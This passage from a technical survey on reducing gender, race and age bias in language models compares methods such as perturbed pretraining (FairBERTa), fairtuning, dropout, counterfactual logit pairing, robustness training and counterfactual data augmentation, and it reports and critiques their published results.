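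The researchers applied both methods to classifiers' training data, which they had deliberately skewed to make the bias easier to see. They measured the gap between women and men in the true positive rate, the share of examples in a category that the classifier correctly puts there. For biographies sorted by type of job, the gap was 0.105 without treatment, 0.045 with a word list and paired names, and 0.043 with the rewriter. For online comments sorted by toxicity, the word list did better, with a gap of 0.021 against 0.039 for the rewriter, so the rewriter's more natural text did not reliably lead to fairer classifiers.

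But the quality of the examples mattered a lot. When Tokpo and Calders trained their rewriter on uncorrected word swaps, the gap for biographies was 0.097, almost as large as with no treatment. This is a good reason to pay people for examples, but it also suggests that the errors in PANDA may limit how well the perturber works.

In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) compared word swapping with the perturber that Qian and colleagues trained. They pretrained small models similar to BERT on 100 million words, which took about 30 GPU hours instead of more than 500. They measured bias by averaging the models' scores on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. The perturber reduced bias more than word swapping did and slightly improved the model's command of language.

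This is the best evidence that the perturber does better than a word list, but the two treatments differed in other ways. The word list covered only gender, while the perturber also changed race and could make a person non-binary. Word swapping also added copies that made the text about 59% longer, while the perturber replaced the original text. When Trhlik and colleagues instead added the same number of unswapped copies of random sentences, the model's command of language declined as much as it had with word swapping. The perturber's advantage on that measure may therefore come from replacing text instead of adding copies, and a word list can also be used to replace text.

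Trhlik and colleagues left age out because the perturber made more mistakes with it. Newer methods try to get natural text in other ways. For example, *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) uses a large language model to rephrase word-swapped sentences.

### FairBERTa

Qian and colleagues tested the effect of perturbed text in pretraining by training FairBERTa, which has the same design as RoBERTa, on text that the perturber had rewritten. They made one version with 16 gigabytes of text from books and Wikipedia and another with RoBERTa's full 160 gigabytes, which took about three days on 256 graphics processors. Perturbation kept the amount of text the same.

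The table gives their results on three intrinsic tests. Lower is better for WEAT/SEAT (reported here as the percentage of significant tests) and HolisticBias, and 50 is ideal for CrowS-Pairs.

| Test | RoBERTa, 160GB | FairBERTa, 160GB | RoBERTa, 16GB | FairBERTa, 16GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT/SEAT | 60.0 | 36.7 | 53.5 | 40.0 |
| HolisticBias, gender | 40.6 | 35.7 | 36.1 | 19.9 |
| HolisticBias, race | 28.4 | 27.6 | 27.3 | 23.8 |
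| HolisticBias, age | 36.4 | 41.7 | 42.9 | 38.9 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 55.0 | 51.5 | 52.3 | 51.9 |
| CrowS-Pairs, race | 53.9 | 57.6 | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| CrowS-Pairs, age | 66.7 | 63.2 | 50.6 | 63.2 |

FairBERTa does better in ten of the 14 comparisons, worse in three and the same in one. The largest improvement at 160GB is in WEAT/SEAT, where the share of significant tests falls from 60.0% to 36.7%. Results for gender improve on both of the other tests at both sizes, as one might expect from a perturber that learned mostly from gender changes.

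The results for race and age are less consistent. At 160GB, the CrowS-Pairs score for race moved further from the ideal, from 53.9 to 57.6, although the HolisticBias score improved slightly. For age, the HolisticBias score worsened from 36.4 to 41.7, while the CrowS-Pairs score improved. At 16GB, the HolisticBias score for age improved, but the CrowS-Pairs score worsened from almost perfect to 63.2.

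Qian and colleagues suggest that age is difficult because people express it in many ways. For example, "I was born 25 years ago" contains no age word that a word list would catch. The researchers also attribute some of the contradictions between tests to known flaws in CrowS-Pairs.

Chance may also play a part. The CrowS-Pairs age scores are consistent with a set of 87 sentence pairs in which the models scored the stereotypical sentence higher in 44, 55 or 58 pairs. If so, the improvement at 160GB is a difference of three pairs, which is less than the standard error of about five points for a score based on 87 pairs. The deterioration at 16GB is a difference of 11 pairs, which is harder to attribute to chance but is still weak evidence.

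Qian and colleagues trained both 16GB models themselves, but at 160GB they compared FairBERTa with the RoBERTa model that its developers had already released. They trained FairBERTa with the same settings, but some of the difference between the 160GB models could still come from details of the two training runs. The 16GB comparison is better controlled, and its largest change is the fall in HolisticBias for gender from 36.1 to 19.9.

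*The Devil is in the Neurons* (2024) searched RoBERTa and FairBERTa for neurons, the individual units of the network, that seemed to contribute to social bias. The average number was similar, at 10.35 in RoBERTa and 10.06 in FairBERTa, but the share located in the first two of the model's 12 layers was 2.9% in RoBERTa and 26.0% in FairBERTa. The paper suggests that neurons far from the output have less influence on what the model produces. On this interpretation, perturbed pretraining weakened the effect of biased associations without removing them.

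The perturbed text did not make FairBERTa less capable. Qian and colleagues finetuned FairBERTa and RoBERTa on six tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. Both models averaged 83.3 when trained on 16GB of text. With 160GB, FairBERTa averaged 84.7 and RoBERTa averaged 84.3.

### Fairtuning and the fairscore

Few developers can afford to pretrain a model again, so Qian and colleagues also tried perturbing only the finetuning data. They call this fairtuning. The perturber rewrites the examples for a task, each example keeps its original label, and the model then trains on the rewritten examples.

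To measure the result, they proposed the fairscore. For a classifier f and a set X of test texts that contain demographic information, it is

fairscore = (number of texts x in X for which f(x) ≠ f(x̃)) ÷ (number of texts in X)

where x̃ is the perturber's rewrite of x. If a classifier reads 200 reviews that mention people and gives a different answer for six of them after perturbation, its fairscore is 3%. Lower is better. The advantage over a test such as BBQ is that nobody has to write new questions, because the perturber can turn any set of classification examples into a test.

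Fairscore is only meaningful alongside accuracy, because a classifier that gave every text the same label would be useless but have a perfect fairscore of 0. Fairscore also ignores the direction of a change, so a classifier that consistently rates reviews lower when they mention Asian names can get the same fairscore as one that changes its answers in no particular pattern.

Qian and colleagues calculated the fairscore for five GLUE tasks. These are the averages:

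| Model | Ordinary finetuning | Fairtuning |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, 16GB | 4.75 | 4.08 |
| FairBERTa, 16GB | 4.25 | 3.39 |
| RoBERTa, 160GB | 4.66 | 3.23 |
| FairBERTa, 160GB | 3.57 | 3.19 |

Fairtuning lowered the fairscore for all four models, by 0.84 percentage points on average. This prevented fewer than one changed prediction per 100 texts, but the fairscore was already low, so it fell by about a fifth.

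Qian and colleagues describe the benefits of perturbed pretraining and fairtuning as additive. That fits the results for the 16GB models, where fairtuned FairBERTa scored 0.69 points lower than fairtuned RoBERTa. At 160GB, the difference was only 0.04 points (3.19 against 3.23). By this measure, a developer who already had the 160GB RoBERTa and planned to fairtune it would have gained almost nothing from pretraining FairBERTa for three days on 256 processors.

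They also say that fairtuning does not reduce accuracy, but the average GLUE score fell in all four models, by between 0.4 and 0.9 points. Scores on some individual tasks rose. The largest drop was 2.7 points, for the smaller FairBERTa on RTE, which tests whether a model can tell if one text follows from another. Both the losses in accuracy and the improvement in fairscore are modest. For the larger FairBERTa, fairtuning lowered the average GLUE score by 0.56 points and the fairscore, where lower is better, by 0.38.

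### How much the fairscore results can bear

Some of the test sets are very small. Qian and colleagues report the share of examples that they perturbed, 47% for RTE and 22.5% for the sentiment task SST-2, but not the number, which can be estimated from the fairscores. All the SST-2 fairscores are multiples of 0.51%, which is one text in 196, and 22.5% of the 872 examples in the standard SST-2 evaluation set is also 196. Seven of the eight RTE fairscores fit a set of 124 texts, close to the 130 expected from 47% of the 277 examples in RTE's evaluation set.

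The RTE fairscore is based on 124 texts, so one changed prediction moves it by 0.8 points. Fairtuning never improved this score. It stayed at 6.45 for the smaller FairBERTa and rose for the other three models. The largest rise, from 3.23 to 6.45 for the larger FairBERTa, came from only four more texts, an increase from four to eight. The average weights all five tasks equally, so a single RTE text moves it by 0.16 points, four times the difference between the two larger fairtuned models.

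The small sets can hide a real effect or produce a false one. Without RTE, the average reduction from fairtuning would be about 1.4 points instead of 0.84. The most convincing result comes from QQP, where the model decides whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. QQP has roughly 8,000 perturbed texts, and fairtuning reduced the fairscore in all four models, for example from 7.60 to 3.22 in the larger RoBERTa.

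QQP is also the task where the labels are least certain to be right after perturbation. Fairtuning and the fairscore both assume that changing a group reference doesn't change the correct answer. Qian and colleagues describe a case where it would. "John saw his aunt" does not imply "John saw his uncle", but if the perturber changes "aunt" to "uncle", the sentences become identical and the first implies the second. A classifier that changed its answer would be right, and the fairscore would count the change as bias.

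To find out how often this happens, one expert relabelled 25 perturbed examples from each of the five tasks. The new labels matched the old ones for all 75 examples from RTE, SST-2 and CoLA, a test of whether a sentence is acceptable English. They matched for 21 of 25 in QNLI, a question-answering task, and 20 of 25 in QQP. Qian and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements to errors in the original data, and to sexual content in QQP that made perturbation change the meaning more drastically. With so few examples and only one expert, the check can rule out widespread problems but can't give a reliable error rate.

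Demir and colleagues check the assumption case by case. They collected about 2,500 pairs of counterfactual prompts and labelled each pair by whether the demographic information affects what a correct response requires.

A more basic problem is that the same perturber produces both the training data and the test. A fairtuned model was trained on this perturber's rewrites, including the names and mistakes it tends to produce, so part of the improvement could come from familiarity with the perturber's style. If the perturber misses some kinds of group reference, they stay unchanged in both the training data and the test, and the fairscore can't detect any bias they cause.

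The perturber also changes things that have nothing to do with groups. In the example about the eleven-year-old, it changed the age but also capitalised "i" and "march". A classifier might change its answer because of a correction like this, particularly in CoLA, where the task is to judge whether the English is acceptable. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that the perturber improved their model's command of language by tidying up badly written sentences in the pretraining text.

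A test with human rewrites, or with rewrites from an unrelated program, would show how much of the improvement is real. Qian and colleagues used independent tests for FairBERTa's pretraining, but the fairscore is the only bias measure they report for fairtuning. The evidence that fairtuning reduces bias is therefore weaker than the evidence for perturbed pretraining, even though fairtuning's results look more consistent.

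### English only

Qian and colleagues limited their work to English "as spoken by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk". Others have since finetuned multilingual models on PANDA, as in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs* (2024), but PANDA's examples are still in English. Tokpo and Calders point out that a perturber for another language would need a new set of human rewrites, and PANDA took more than 500 people five months to create.

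For languages that mark gender on more words than English does, Qian and colleagues suggest drawing on computational morphology, the study of how programs can analyse and produce word forms. Researchers had already built programs that change the grammatical gender of Arabic words, and had studied the same problem in Italian, where "maestro" (a male teacher) becomes "maestra" (a female one). This is called reinflection because it produces another form of the same word. It can't turn "son" into "daughter", which is a different word, and it doesn't deal with race or age, so an Italian perturber would need both reinflection and the kind of rewriting the English one does.

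## Can the training process be perturbed instead of the text?

Developers can leave the text unchanged and change how the model learns from it. In English, researchers have reduced some measures of group bias by perturbing the model's internal calculations, by penalising it for treating counterfactuals differently, and by training it to withstand word substitutions. Only the first method works without a word list. Perturbing the training can also make bias worse, as one research team found when it added noise to protect the privacy of the training data.

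### Dropout

A neural network processes text in many layers of calculations. Dropout sets a random share of the numbers in these calculations to zero at each training step, so the model can't depend too heavily on any one of them. Its original purpose was to stop models from memorising their training examples. Developers turn it off when training ends.

BERT has separate dropout settings for hidden activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, and for attention weights. An attention weight determines how much the model draws on another word when it computes a word's vector. In "the nurse said that she was tired", a high attention weight between "nurse" and "she" helps the model predict one from the other. With a setting of 0.15, dropout sets that weight to zero in about 15% of training steps, and the model has to use other clues. Webster and colleagues therefore expected higher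 dropout to weaken gendered correlations, and perhaps other unwanted correlations.

The researchers took the public version of BERT Large, which uses a dropout rate of 0.10 for both attention weights and hidden activations, and continued its pretraining on Wikipedia for 100,000 steps with rates of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. The best combination was 0.15 for attention weights and 0.20 for hidden activations. ALBERT's developers had not used dropout, so the researchers tried low rates and got the best results with 0.05. For comparison, they pretrained both models from scratch with counterfactual data augmentation (CDA).

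| Test (lower is better) | BERT | BERT, dropout | BERT, CDA | ALBERT | ALBERT, dropout | ALBERT, CDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Biographies | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| DisCo, gendered nouns | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| DisCo, names | 3.4 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 3.7 |

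The first two rows show how closely the model's choices follow the share of women in each profession. The third shows how steeply the accuracy gap between women and men changes with a profession's gender balance, and the last two give the number of gender-linked words per template.

In BERT, dropout improved every result except the one for biographies. It differed most from CDA on the test with names. CDA hardly changed that score because its word list contained no names, while dropout, which uses no word list, reduced it from 3.4 to 0.7. In ALBERT, dropout reduced the correlations in coreference and sentence similarity but made both DisCo scores worse.

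Dropout also made BERT somewhat less accurate. Its coreference score fell from 0.93 to 0.88, compared with 0.92 for CDA. Its average sentence similarity score fell from 0.89 to 0.82, with a standard deviation of 0.15 over five finetuning runs, so at least one run must have gone badly. When Webster and colleagues froze most of BERT's layers and finetuned only the rest, the dropout model lost accuracy but the CDA model did not. They suggest that dropout had removed some useful features. *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models* (2023) similarly warns that a model with more dropout may fail to learn desirable associations.

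The comparison probably overstates dropout's benefit a little, because the untreated BERT didn't get the extra 100,000 steps of training and the researchers chose the dropout settings that scored best on these same tests.

Webster and colleagues recommend keeping dropout, but developers of large models have mostly abandoned it. Large models are usually trained on each text only once, so memorisation is less of a problem. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, pretrained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters with and without dropout. The models without it were better at predicting text, recognising grammatical sentences and answering questions. The study didn't measure bias, so it doesn't contradict the earlier results, but it suggests that using dropout throughout pretraining makes models perform worse. A developer could instead pretrain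 without dropout and add a short phase with it at the end, as Webster and colleagues did with ALBERT.

### Counterfactual logit pairing

Dropout weakens associations indiscriminately, whereas counterfactual logit pairing targets those involving listed group words. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) developed it for classifiers that detect toxic comments, in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*. One such classifier rated "Some people are gay" as 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" as 2% likely.

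A classifier of this kind first computes a number called a logit and then converts it into a probability. A logit of 0 means 50%, a logit of 2 means about 88%, and a logit of −2 means about 12%. Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is, and logit pairing adds a second term to it:

total loss = task loss + λ × |logit of the text − logit of its counterfactual|

The weight λ determines how much the second term matters. During training, a program makes one random counterfactual for each text by replacing its identity terms with others from a list.

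Suppose the classifier gives "Some people are gay" a logit of 2 and "Some people are straight" a logit of −2. The first sentence's correct label is "not toxic", so its task loss is −ln(1 − 0.88), or about 2.1. The logits differ by 4, so with λ = 1 the total loss is 6.1. If training brings both logits to −2, the difference falls to zero and the task loss to 0.13. If training brings both to 2, the difference is also zero, but the task loss stays at 2.1. The difference term therefore only makes the two predictions agree, and the task loss is still needed to make them correct.

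Garg and colleagues trained classifiers on 160,000 Wikipedia comments, using 35 identity terms for the counterfactuals and holding others back for testing. They compared logit pairing with two other methods: adding counterfactuals to the training data, and "blindness", which replaces every listed identity term with the same placeholder. The first two columns of results show the average difference in predicted probability between a non-toxic comment and its counterfactuals. The last two show how much the share of correct answers varies between identity terms.

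| Method | Difference, training terms | Difference, held-out terms | Variation on non-toxic comments | Variation on toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Added counterfactuals | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.083 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.039 | 0.104 |
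| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.041 | 0.112 |

On the training terms, logit pairing worked far better than adding counterfactuals. But on held-out terms, even its strongest version removed only about a sixth of the difference, so most of the benefit was limited to the training terms. Overall performance hardly changed, with all methods having an AUC (the probability that the classifier rates a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one) between 0.962 and 0.964.

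The strongest version also missed more toxic comments. Among test comments with identity terms, it misclassified 83 toxic ones that the untreated classifier had got right, and it corrected only 20 of the untreated classifier's mistakes. Some of these errors follow from the method's assumption that a text and its counterfactual should get the same label. "That's so gay" is an insult in a way that "That's so straight" isn't. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 comments were cases like this, which leaves 56 that the assumption doesn't explain.

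The researchers tried applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments, where such cases should be rarer. This made little difference, because training still pulled the identity terms' vectors close together, and the classifier then treated the terms alike in toxic comments too. A small λ seems a better compromise. With λ = 0.05, the difference on training terms halved, and the classifier's accuracy varied less between identity terms on both toxic and non-toxic comments.

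A chatbot's answer has no single logit to compare. Demir and colleagues considered penalising differences between the next-word probabilities that a chatbot computes for two counterfactual prompts, but this would also penalise harmless differences, such as a changed pronoun. They instead compare the average scores that a reward model, a program trained to rate answers, gives to the answers for each prompt. Reward models can be biased too, so their final method rewrites the answers to one prompt to fit the other and scores both sets under the same prompt. They report that their methods reduced the differences between groups while preserving the quality of the answers, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a chatbot learns to get higher scores, increased those differences.

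### Robustness to word substitutions

Some researchers train classifiers to resist attempts to fool them by replacing words with near-synonyms. A classifier's prediction for a text is certifiably robust if no combination of permitted substitutions can change it. Trying every combination is impractical, because a ten-word sentence with eight substitutes for each word has about 3.5 billion versions.

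Interval bound propagation (IBP) avoids this by finding the range of values that each word's vector could take across all its substitutes, then calculating layer by layer how far the output could move. This gives an upper limit on the loss, and training reduces a weighted mix of that limit and the ordinary loss. Another method, SAFER, makes random substitutions during training and then checks whether the correct answer leads by a wide enough margin to be safe.

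Pruksachatkun, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?*, tested whether this training also reduces group bias. They added up how far each group's error rates differ from the overall rates, so a score of zero would mean equal error rates. For example, if a classifier wrongly flags 10% of all harmless comments but 15% of those that mention lesbians, that group adds 0.05 to the score. The toxicity score covers both harmless comments wrongly flagged and toxic comments missed, while the biography score covers only how often the classifier recognises a person's occupation.

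These are the results for a small neural network:

| Training | Toxicity: differences in error rates | Toxicity: AUC | Biographies: differences in error rates | Biographies: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.508 | 0.957 | 0.131 | 0.787 |
| IBP | 0.184 | 0.913 | 0.127 | 0.743 |
| IBP with gender pairs | 0.237 | 0.947 | 0.104 | 0.749 |
| Debiased word vectors | 0.525 | 0.951 | 0.106 | 0.767 |

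IBP reduced the differences in toxicity detection by almost two thirds, although its list of substitutes did not deliberately include gender swaps. For example, the substitutes for "girl" included "women" but not "boy". BERT trained with SAFER showed a similar improvement, from 0.553 to 0.286. Three methods designed specifically to reduce bias, including the debiased word vectors in the table, barely reduced the differences.

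The results for biographies are less favourable. Plain IBP barely reduced the differences and did worse than all three dedicated methods. Adding pairs such as "he" and "she" to the substitutes lowered the score to 0.104, but debiased word vectors did almost as well and reduced accuracy less. Adding the same pairs made the toxicity results worse. Pruksachatkun and colleagues suggest this happened because the pairs covered only women and men, while the toxicity test also covered transgender and non-binary people and several sexual orientations.

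The researchers acknowledge that a useless classifier can also have equal error rates and a low fairscore. With IBP, the part of the toxicity score that concerns false alarms fell from 0.197 to 0.005. The classifier could have become fair, or it could have almost stopped flagging comments. AUC can't show which happened, because it doesn't depend on the classifier's threshold for flagging comments.

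There is some evidence that the classifiers relied less on gender. Pruksachatkun and colleagues used a program that estimates which words influenced each decision. In a set of comments, 37 of the most influential words for the ordinary network were gender words, compared with 23 for the network trained with IBP. But the researchers had chosen comments that the ordinary network got wrong and the IBP network got right, so one would expect such a difference.

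### When noise makes bias worse

Differential privacy is a way to train a model without revealing much about any one training example. It guarantees that adding or removing an example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance. A lower ε means stricter privacy. The training procedure limits the size of each example's gradient, the adjustment that example would make to the model, and then adds random noise.

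The limit on gradient size affects unusual examples most, because the model predicts them badly and they produce large gradients. With a limit of 0.1, a gradient of size 0.2 loses half its strength and one of size 0.4 loses three quarters. If sentences that contradict a stereotype are rare in the training text, the model may learn less from them than from sentences that confirm it, so the limit may not weaken stereotypes as dropout does.

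In *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning*, Srivastava, Mardziel and colleagues (2024) finetuned DistilGPT2, a small generative model, on Wikipedia text with and without differential privacy. They gave it pairs of prompts about women and men. The continuations for women were more toxic on average, by 0.018 before finetuning and 0.016 after ordinary finetuning. With differential privacy, the difference was between 0.052 and 0.087, and all six of their measures of gender bias got worse.

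Gradients were larger for text with many female words than for text with many male words, and differential privacy widened this gap, which fits the explanation. However, the bias did not rise steadily as privacy became stricter, and in the toxicity test the strictest of the three settings had the smallest difference. On StereoSet's items about race and religion, the model preferred the stereotype in 60.2% of cases before finetuning, 57.3% after ordinary finetuning and 58.2% to 60.1% with differential privacy. In that test, privacy seems to have prevented an improvement rather than added new bias.

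Srivastava and colleagues then used CDA to make counter-stereotypical sentences more common. In one experiment, the toxicity difference was 0.027 without privacy, 0.098 with privacy, and 0.065 with both privacy and CDA, so CDA removed about half of the increase. They also varied the share of the text that they augmented, from none to all of it. On the four measures for which they report a correlation, bias tended to increase less when the share was larger, but they compared only five shares, and only one of the correlations is statistically significant.

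Other studies disagree about the direction of the effect. *Trade-Offs Between Fairness and Privacy in Language Modeling* (2023) found no harmful effect on bias in GPT-2. Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026), in *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, tested VaultGemma, which was pretrained with differential privacy. It scored 58.0 on CrowS-Pairs, closer to the ideal of 50 than a similar-sized model without privacy (63.0), but the results for text the models generated were mixed. The two models came from different families, so privacy may not be the only reason for the difference. Srivastava and colleagues' comparison is better controlled because they finetuned the same model, DistilGPT2, on the same text, but that model has only 82 million parameters.

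*Does Differential Privacy Impact Bias in Pretrained NLP Models?* (Islam, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the choice of bias measure matters. The researchers finetuned BERT to detect toxic comments in two datasets. Under strict privacy, error rates became more equal across most groups, mainly because the classifier got worse for everyone. In one dataset, the share of toxic comments it caught fell from 62% to 37%. AUC-based measures, which test how well the classifier separates toxic from harmless comments that mention a group, got worse for all six groups.

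### What each method needs

| Method | Word list | Labels | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | None | None | 3.5 hours on a grid of 8 × 16 TPUs (Google's AI chips) for BERT Large |
| Logit pairing | Group terms to swap | Task labels | Roughly double ordinary training, since the model also processes a counterfactual of each text |
| Robustness training | Substitutes for each word, which a program can collect | Task labels | 34 to 53 hours per dataset on cloud servers |
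| CDA in pretraining, for comparison | Pairs of group words | None | 36 hours on the same grid of TPUs for BERT Large |

Dropout needs the least preparation, but a developer can't choose which associations it weakens. Logit pairing offers the most control, provided that someone has listed the relevant terms and decided when a swap should leave the answer unchanged. The counterfactuals can also come from a language model instead of a word list. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) generated them with instructions such as "make this not about Muslims". Differential privacy is not a debiasing method, so a developer who needs it for other reasons may also need CDA and its word list.

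None of the methods requires group labels during training, but checking for equal error rates requires test examples with group labels. Dropout is the simplest method to try in languages other than English because it doesn't depend on vocabulary.

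## How much do these methods help when they are compared in English?

In English, counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) has repeatedly lowered BERT's gender bias scores, usually by about one to four points out of 100. Results for race and religion, and for generative models such as GPT-2, depend on the test and training details. Experiments on newer models suggest that extra training on unaltered text can lower the scores as much as CDA does.

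### Five techniques on four models

Meade and colleagues compared five debiasing techniques on BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and the small version of GPT-2. For CDA and dropout, they took the finished model and trained it for another 2,000 steps on a tenth of English Wikipedia, either with swapped group words or with higher dropout rates. The other three techniques don't retrain the model:

- SentenceDebias finds the directions in which sentence vectors move when only the group word changes, and subtracts them.
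- INLP (iterative nullspace projection) trains a classifier to predict the group from the model's vectors, removes the information the classifier used, and repeats the process.
- Self-Debias gives the model a prompt that announces discriminatory text, notes which words become more likely, and makes those words less likely in the real output.

The table shows the StereoSet stereotype scores for CDA and dropout, averaged over three runs. The ideal is 50.

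| Axis | Model | Untreated | CDA | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | BERT | 60.3 | 59.5 | 60.3 |
| Gender | ALBERT | 59.9 | 56.9 | 57.4 |
| Gender | RoBERTa | 66.3 | 64.0 | 66.2 |
| Gender | GPT-2 | 62.7 | 64.0 | 63.1 |
| Race | BERT | 57.0 | 56.7 | 57.0 |
| Race | ALBERT | 57.5 | 53.5 | 51.6 |
| Race | RoBERTa | 61.7 | 60.9 | 60.5 |
| Race | GPT-2 | 58.9 | 57.5 | 57.5 |
| Religion | BERT | 59.7 | 58.5 | 59.7 |
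| Religion | ALBERT | 60.3 | 56.5 | 54.7 |
| Religion | RoBERTa | 64.3 | 63.8 | 62.5 |
| Religion | GPT-2 | 63.3 | 64.1 | 64.3 |

CDA improved 10 of the 12 scores, but by no more than 2.3 points in models other than ALBERT. Dropout made almost no difference to BERT. Both methods made GPT-2's gender and religion scores slightly worse.

ALBERT's large improvements came with a drop in its language modelling score from 89.8 to between 76 and 78. As a result, its icat for gender, which combines that score with the stereotype score, fell from 71.9 to 67.6 with CDA. Even the best stereotype score in the table, 51.6 for race with dropout, came with a lower icat than the untreated model had (75.0 against 76.3).

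Results on the other tests often differed. With CDA, GPT-2's religion score fell from 62.9 to 51.4 on CrowS-Pairs but rose on StereoSet. CrowS-Pairs has only 105 pairs about religion, so that fall represents 12 pairs. On SEAT, which measures associations in sentence vectors, CDA increased the average effect size for gender in three of the four models, and dropout increased it in all four. For race and religion, CDA reduced the effect size in six of eight cases.

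CDA and dropout had almost the same effect on GPT-2. Both lowered its StereoSet score for race to 57.5 and raised its average SEAT effect size for gender from 0.11 to 0.48. The two treatments have little in common except the extra training on Wikipedia, so that training may explain much of the change. Meade and colleagues did not test GPT-2 with the extra training alone.

Both methods made GPT-2 worse at predicting text, raising its perplexity from 30.2 to 35.3 with CDA and to 37.4 with dropout. BERT's perplexity fell slightly, which the researchers attribute to the additional Wikipedia text. After finetuning on the GLUE tasks, most models did about as well as before. The main exception was ALBERT with dropout, whose average fell from 79.1 to 73.4, largely because it became very poor at judging whether a sentence is acceptable English.

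Meade and colleagues concluded that Self-Debias was the strongest of the five techniques. It improved 11 of the 12 StereoSet scores, including all three for GPT-2. But it works only while a model is generating text and doesn't change the model, so it can't help a developer who wants to finetune a less biased classifier.

### Training a small part of the model

CDA doesn't require a developer to change the whole model. Xie and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models*, froze BERT and GPT-2 and trained only a small number of added parameters on Wikipedia text with swapped group words. They compared three ways of adding them:

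- Adapter tuning inserts a small network into each layer of the model.
- Prefix tuning adds vectors to each layer that the attention mechanism can draw on, as if there were extra words before the text.
- Prompt tuning adds such vectors only at the input.

For gender, the adapters had 304,320 parameters, less than 0.3% of the total in either model. The researchers repeated each experiment five times and also trained the whole model for comparison. These are the average results for gender:

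| Training | BERT, StereoSet | BERT, CrowS-Pairs | BERT, perplexity | GPT-2, StereoSet | GPT-2, CrowS-Pairs | GPT-2, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3 | 57.3 | 5.2 | 62.7 | 56.9 | 29.7 |
| Whole model | 56.4 | 56.1 | 5.5 | 61.9 | 55.9 | 81.8 |
| Adapters | 56.0 | 51.7 | 4.9 | 60.3 | 52.3 | 35.3 |
| Prefix | 57.8 | 53.6 | 4.4 | 61.4 | 54.7 | 31.4 |
| Prompt | 58.1 | 57.6 | 4.6 | 61.3 | 54.1 | 30.6 |

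Adapters gave the best bias scores in both models. They also damaged GPT-2 much less than training the whole model, which nearly tripled its perplexity. They took slightly less computing time, with BERT needing four to five hours instead of six.

The training changed the models' performance on a test of factual knowledge. With adapters, BERT's top ten answers included the correct one 22.0% of the time, down from 28.7% before the training. GPT-2, which started much lower, improved from 10.9% to 14.1%, probably because the Wikipedia text used in training contains many facts.

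Race and religion are harder to swap because there are more than two groups. If a sentence mentions a church and a mosque, careless swapping could turn both into a synagogue. Xie and Lukasiewicz therefore gave each group in a sentence a different replacement, used that replacement throughout the sentence, and made two altered copies of each sentence.

Even so, the results were much weaker than for gender. In three of the eight combinations of model, axis and test, all involving BERT, none of the small-scale methods produced a statistically significant improvement. Some made the bias worse. On the CrowS-Pairs items about religion, BERT's score rose from 62.9 to 68.0 with adapters and to 83.1 with prompt tuning.

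Xie and Lukasiewicz suggest that the word lists are partly to blame, because the lists for race and religion are shorter and contain more ambiguous words. Meade and colleagues' list for race, for example, has only six sets of words, two of which include the ambiguous word "black".

### Richer counterfactuals

Some newer methods try to preserve a model's command of language by improving the swapped text. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* introduces one called Context-CDA, which prepares the text in three steps:

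1. A program swaps the gendered words in a collection of news commentary.
2. A larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, rephrases each swapped sentence and adds context, so that it reads more like natural text.
3. A filter removes the 30% of sentences about which the model to be debiased is most uncertain.

The filter uses semantic entropy, which measures uncertainty about meaning rather than wording. For each sentence, a language model produces several rephrasings. Another test groups the rephrasings that imply each other, and the program adds the probabilities within each group. The entropy is the average of −log p over the groups, where p is a group's total probability. If every rephrasing means the same thing, there is one group with a probability of 1, and the entropy is 0. Four equally likely meanings would give −log 0.25, or about 1.39.

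The researchers then finetuned five small models on the remaining sentences. These are their results for BERT and GPT-2:

| Model and training | StereoSet (ideal 50) | CrowS-Pairs (ideal 50) | Language modelling (higher is better) | icat (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, untreated | 60.0 | 58.0 | 79.9 | 64.0 |
| BERT, CDA | 58.6 | 55.0 | 68.4 | 56.7 |
| BERT, Context-CDA | 57.8 | 53.4 | 78.7 | 66.5 |
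| GPT-2, untreated | 63.2 | 51.5 | 77.5 | 57.0 |
| GPT-2, CDA | 57.3 | 50.0 | 69.6 | 59.4 |
| GPT-2, Context-CDA | 56.1 | 50.8 | 75.3 | 66.0 |

Context-CDA's main advantage over plain CDA is that it harms language modelling less. In BERT, plain CDA lowered the language modelling score by 11.5 points, while Context-CDA lowered it by only 1.2. Their stereotype scores differ by little more than a point. Context-CDA did better than plain CDA on only one of three tests of behaviour in tasks with BERT, and on none with GPT-2.

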